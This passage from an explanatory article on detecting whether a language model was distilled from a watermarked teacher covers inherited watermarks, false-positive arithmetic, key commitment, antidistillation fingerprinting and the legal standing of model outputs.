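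A mark may also pass through a chain of students. The main teacher in Chang and colleagues' experiments was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text, so their students were two steps from R1. Suppose each student learns a tenth of the bias in its training text. If the first teacher's green share is 25 percentage points above normal, the first student's will be 2.5 points above and the second student's 0.25. Detecting the second student would take 100 times as many predictions as detecting the first. With a single fixed green list, however, students can become almost as strongly marked as their teacher, so the mark could pass along the chain with little loss.

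In the simplest case, a company downloads a marked student and fine-tunes it for its own product, with no new distillation. The product can keep the mark even though the company has never used the original teacher's text.

Providers could make the source easier to identify by using a separate watermark key for accounts they suspect of distillation. Little of that text would reach the public web, so a positive test for that key would suggest that the training text came from those accounts. However, the account holders could still resell the text, and each key would mark less text, making its watermark harder to detect.

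### How often a flag would be right

Even without indirect contamination, the chance that a flagged developer is guilty depends on the share of suspects who are guilty, how often the test catches them, and its false-positive rate.

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 models, of which 500 (5%) are guilty. With a three-token window, the gradient test detected 45% of students at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At those rates, it would flag 225 guilty models and about 9.5 of the 9,500 innocent ones, so about 96% of flagged models would be guilty. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 65% of students. It would flag 325 guilty models and 95 innocent ones, so about 77% of flagged models would be guilty.

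In general, if π is the share of suspects who are guilty, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the probability that a flag is right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table shows how this changes with the assumptions.

| Guilty suspects | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 45% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 5% | 45% | 0.5% | 83% |
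| 1% | 45% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 5% | 65% | 1% | 77% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 41% |

The row with a 0.5% rate represents a provider whose key happens to give five times as many false positives as it should. The last row uses the token count's detection rate for a three-token window. That test misses so many unauthorized distillations that most of its few positives would be false, even at a strict threshold.

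The share of suspects who are guilty is the hardest figure to know. If account records already suggest even odds that a company distilled the teacher, a positive test would make the case very strong. The same result from a routine scan of every available model would deserve more caution. A negative result changes little. If 5% of suspects are guilty and the test detects 45% of them, a suspect who tests negative still has about a 2.8% chance of being guilty.

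Indirect contamination makes the accusation weaker than these figures suggest. Suppose that 2% of the innocent developers in the first example had trained on marked text from a public dataset, and that the test detected 45% of their models too. That would add about 86 flags. The test would be correct about their training data, but only about 70% of all flags would point to a guilty developer. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because these models do carry the mark. Even a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ from an open-weight test has this weakness, since it rules out coincidence but not the possibility that the developer got the marked text indirectly.

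Testing many models also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests 100 innocent models independently at a 0.1% threshold, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. At a 1% threshold, the chance is 63%. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the auditor could divide 1% by the number of models and require a p-value of at most 0.0001 for each. The gradient test would then need 9,999 decoy keys instead of 999, which would take about 4,500 processor-hours to prepare.

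An unlucky key can produce false alarms on several models at once, so the results for different models are not fully independent. Retesting the same model with new prompts does not remove this problem. The auditor must also allow for every subject, window length and scoring method tried.

### Proving the result to outsiders

Providers have good reason to keep their keys secret, since anyone with a key can recognise the watermark and may find it easier to remove. According to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026), most people still could not test text for Claude's watermark in November 2026. Anthropic had promised in August to offer a detection service soon. A service that scores single passages would not be enough to test a student model, whose watermark is much fainter.

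Without the key, outsiders have to trust the accuser's calculation. They also have to trust that the accuser chose the key before seeing the student's replies. Someone who tried 1,000 random keys on an innocent model would expect about one to give a p-value of 0.001 or less, and could then present that key as the real one.

A provider can rule this out by committing to the key in advance. It runs the key, together with a long random number, through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the result with a date. The published value does not reveal the key. If the provider later gives an auditor the key and the random number, the auditor can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published value. The provider should publish this value before the suspect model's release, and ideally before it begins using the key.

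The provider should commit to the test in the same way, specifying the subject, the prompts, the number of replies, the scoring method and the threshold. Otherwise the provider could try many versions and report only the most favourable.

Chang and colleagues envisage the teacher's owner or an authorised third party running the audit. An outside auditor is more convincing, particularly if it collects and stores the replies itself, since the suspect's owner can change the model at any time. The auditor doesn't need to see any key for the gradient test. It should check that the provider used the committed key for customers, by testing answers that customers saved before the dispute. It can also mix in unlabelled replies from models known not to have been trained on the teacher's outputs, to see how often the method produces false alarms.

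Someone might also imitate an inherited mark to implicate an innocent developer, so even a well-run test needs supporting evidence.

### Other ways to detect distillation

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for detecting distillation often rely on watermarks the provider added to the teacher's outputs beforehand. If the provider served the text without a watermark, an accuser needs another method.

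Membership inference looks for texts that a model predicts unusually well, so it requires the candidate texts and generally the student's probabilities. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) cites several studies in which most such methods did little better than guessing on large language models. It adds that prompting the model to repeat a text is also unreliable. Models often fail to reproduce text they trained on, and they sometimes produce passages that were never in their training data.

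Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. The tester compares the model's predictions on the suspected training set with its predictions on similar texts the model could not have seen. The p-value is valid only if the two sets differ in no other way. A provider could arrange this by generating two answers to each prompt, sending one at random to the customer and keeping the other private. It would need to store both answers and get access to the student's probabilities.

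Account monitoring can provide evidence of who collected the text, which a watermark cannot. It can also detect a campaign before the student model exists, as Anthropic did with MiniMax. But it cannot trace text after a customer resells it, and it provides only indirect evidence of training. 许 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers that detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. That rate does not apply to the conclusion that a particular company trained a particular model.

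Xu and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary watermarks by choosing a mark that students learn more readily. Their method, antidistillation fingerprinting, starts from a keyed green list but changes the size of the boost for each token. A small public model, the proxy, stands in for the unknown student. If the proxy gives a token the probability q, and gives all the green tokens together the probability L, the method adds

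λq(1 − L) to the logit of a green token and −λqL to the logit of a red one,

where λ sets the strength of the fingerprint. Before multiplication by λ, these are the rates at which the proxy's total green probability would rise if the token's logit increased. The method therefore favours tokens that should do most to raise a student's green probability when it trains on them.

Suppose that at one position the teacher and proxy both give a red word a probability of 99% and two green words 0.5% each. An ordinary green-list boost of δ = 6 would make the teacher choose one of the unlikely green words about 80% of the time. With the new method at λ = 140, it would do so about 7% of the time. When a red and a green word each have a probability of 50%, the teacher almost always chooses the green one under either method. The new method therefore mostly affects choices between plausible words.

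To test a student, the auditor gives it many passages that end in different windows and measures the average probability g that it assigns to green tokens. With black-box access, the auditor instead samples one token after each passage and counts the green ones. For n passages and a green list that holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the p-value is

exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

This formula gives a cautious upper bound. With 10,000 passages, γ = 0.5 and a green share of 52%, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly ten times the usual bell-curve estimate for a count of sampled tokens. Like the other guarantees for keyed tests, the bound holds on average over random keys.

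Xu and colleagues compared the two methods at the strengths in the example, which left the teacher about equally accurate on school mathematics problems (67% for the new method and 66% for the green list). They trained 100 students with each fingerprint and another 100 on ordinary text. In their most realistic test, the student was a Llama model, the proxy was a Qwen model, and the auditor saw only sampled tokens. The new method detected 55% of the fingerprinted students without flagging any ordinary ones, compared with 24% for the green list. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the guarantee on false alarms comes from the formula.

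The test was easier than many real audits would be. The auditor used new answers from the teacher, but the problems were the same ones the student had trained on. Even the black-box version requires the student to continue a partly written answer, which some commercial services may not allow.

The fingerprint also makes the teacher's answers worse. The teacher solved about 80% of the problems with λ = 64, but 67% at the strength used in the main comparison. Few providers would accept that loss for all customers, so Xu and colleagues suggest fingerprinting only the answers to suspicious requests. A distiller might then receive a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. In the experiments, the new method kept its advantage for most mixtures but lost it when the marked share was very small.

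| Method | What the accuser needs | What a positive result supports | Error guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited watermark | A key in use before collection, and the student's replies or predictions | Training on keyed text | A p-value, valid on average over keys |
| Antidistillation fingerprint | The same, plus a proxy model and some loss of answer quality | Training on fingerprinted text | A cautious p-value, valid on average over keys |
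| Membership inference | Candidate texts and usually the student's probabilities | Training on those texts | Usually none without reliable comparison models |
| Dataset inference | Suspected training texts, matched unseen texts and usually probabilities | Training on the collection | A p-value if the two sets truly match |
| Account monitoring | Records of the provider's own service | Collection by particular accounts | A measured error rate for requests, but none for training |

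Account monitoring can show who collected the text, and a watermark test can show that a model trained on it. If the provider used a separate watermark key for the suspicious accounts, a positive test for that key would be evidence that the model trained on the text those accounts collected.

### The legal standing of model outputs

Proving that a student model was trained on a teacher's text does not by itself prove that the student's developer broke the law. Ridoan Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that copyright is an uncertain basis for a claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an appeals court confirmed that US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and the US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. If nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, training another model on them is not copyright infringement, at least under traditional doctrine.

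Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and copyright does not cover ideas, systems or methods of operation. Copyright may cover text to which a person contributed enough original expression, but the rights might then belong to the user who wrote it with the model's help, not to the model's provider.

Contract law gives providers a more direct argument. Anthropic says the campaigns it described in February violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the NSA, CISA and FBI also describe breaches of terms of use. To win a contract claim, a provider would normally have to show that the defendant had accepted the terms and then broken them. A watermark test could help show that the provider's text ended up in the defendant's model, but the provider would need account records to connect the defendant to the agreement. A company that bought transcripts or downloaded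 a public dataset may never have accepted the terms.

Some of the conduct that Anthropic describes could be unlawful whatever the status of the text, including using stolen credit cards and access keys to open or run accounts. Evidence for those claims would come from payment and login records, so a provider could pursue them even if the student model showed no sign of the watermark.
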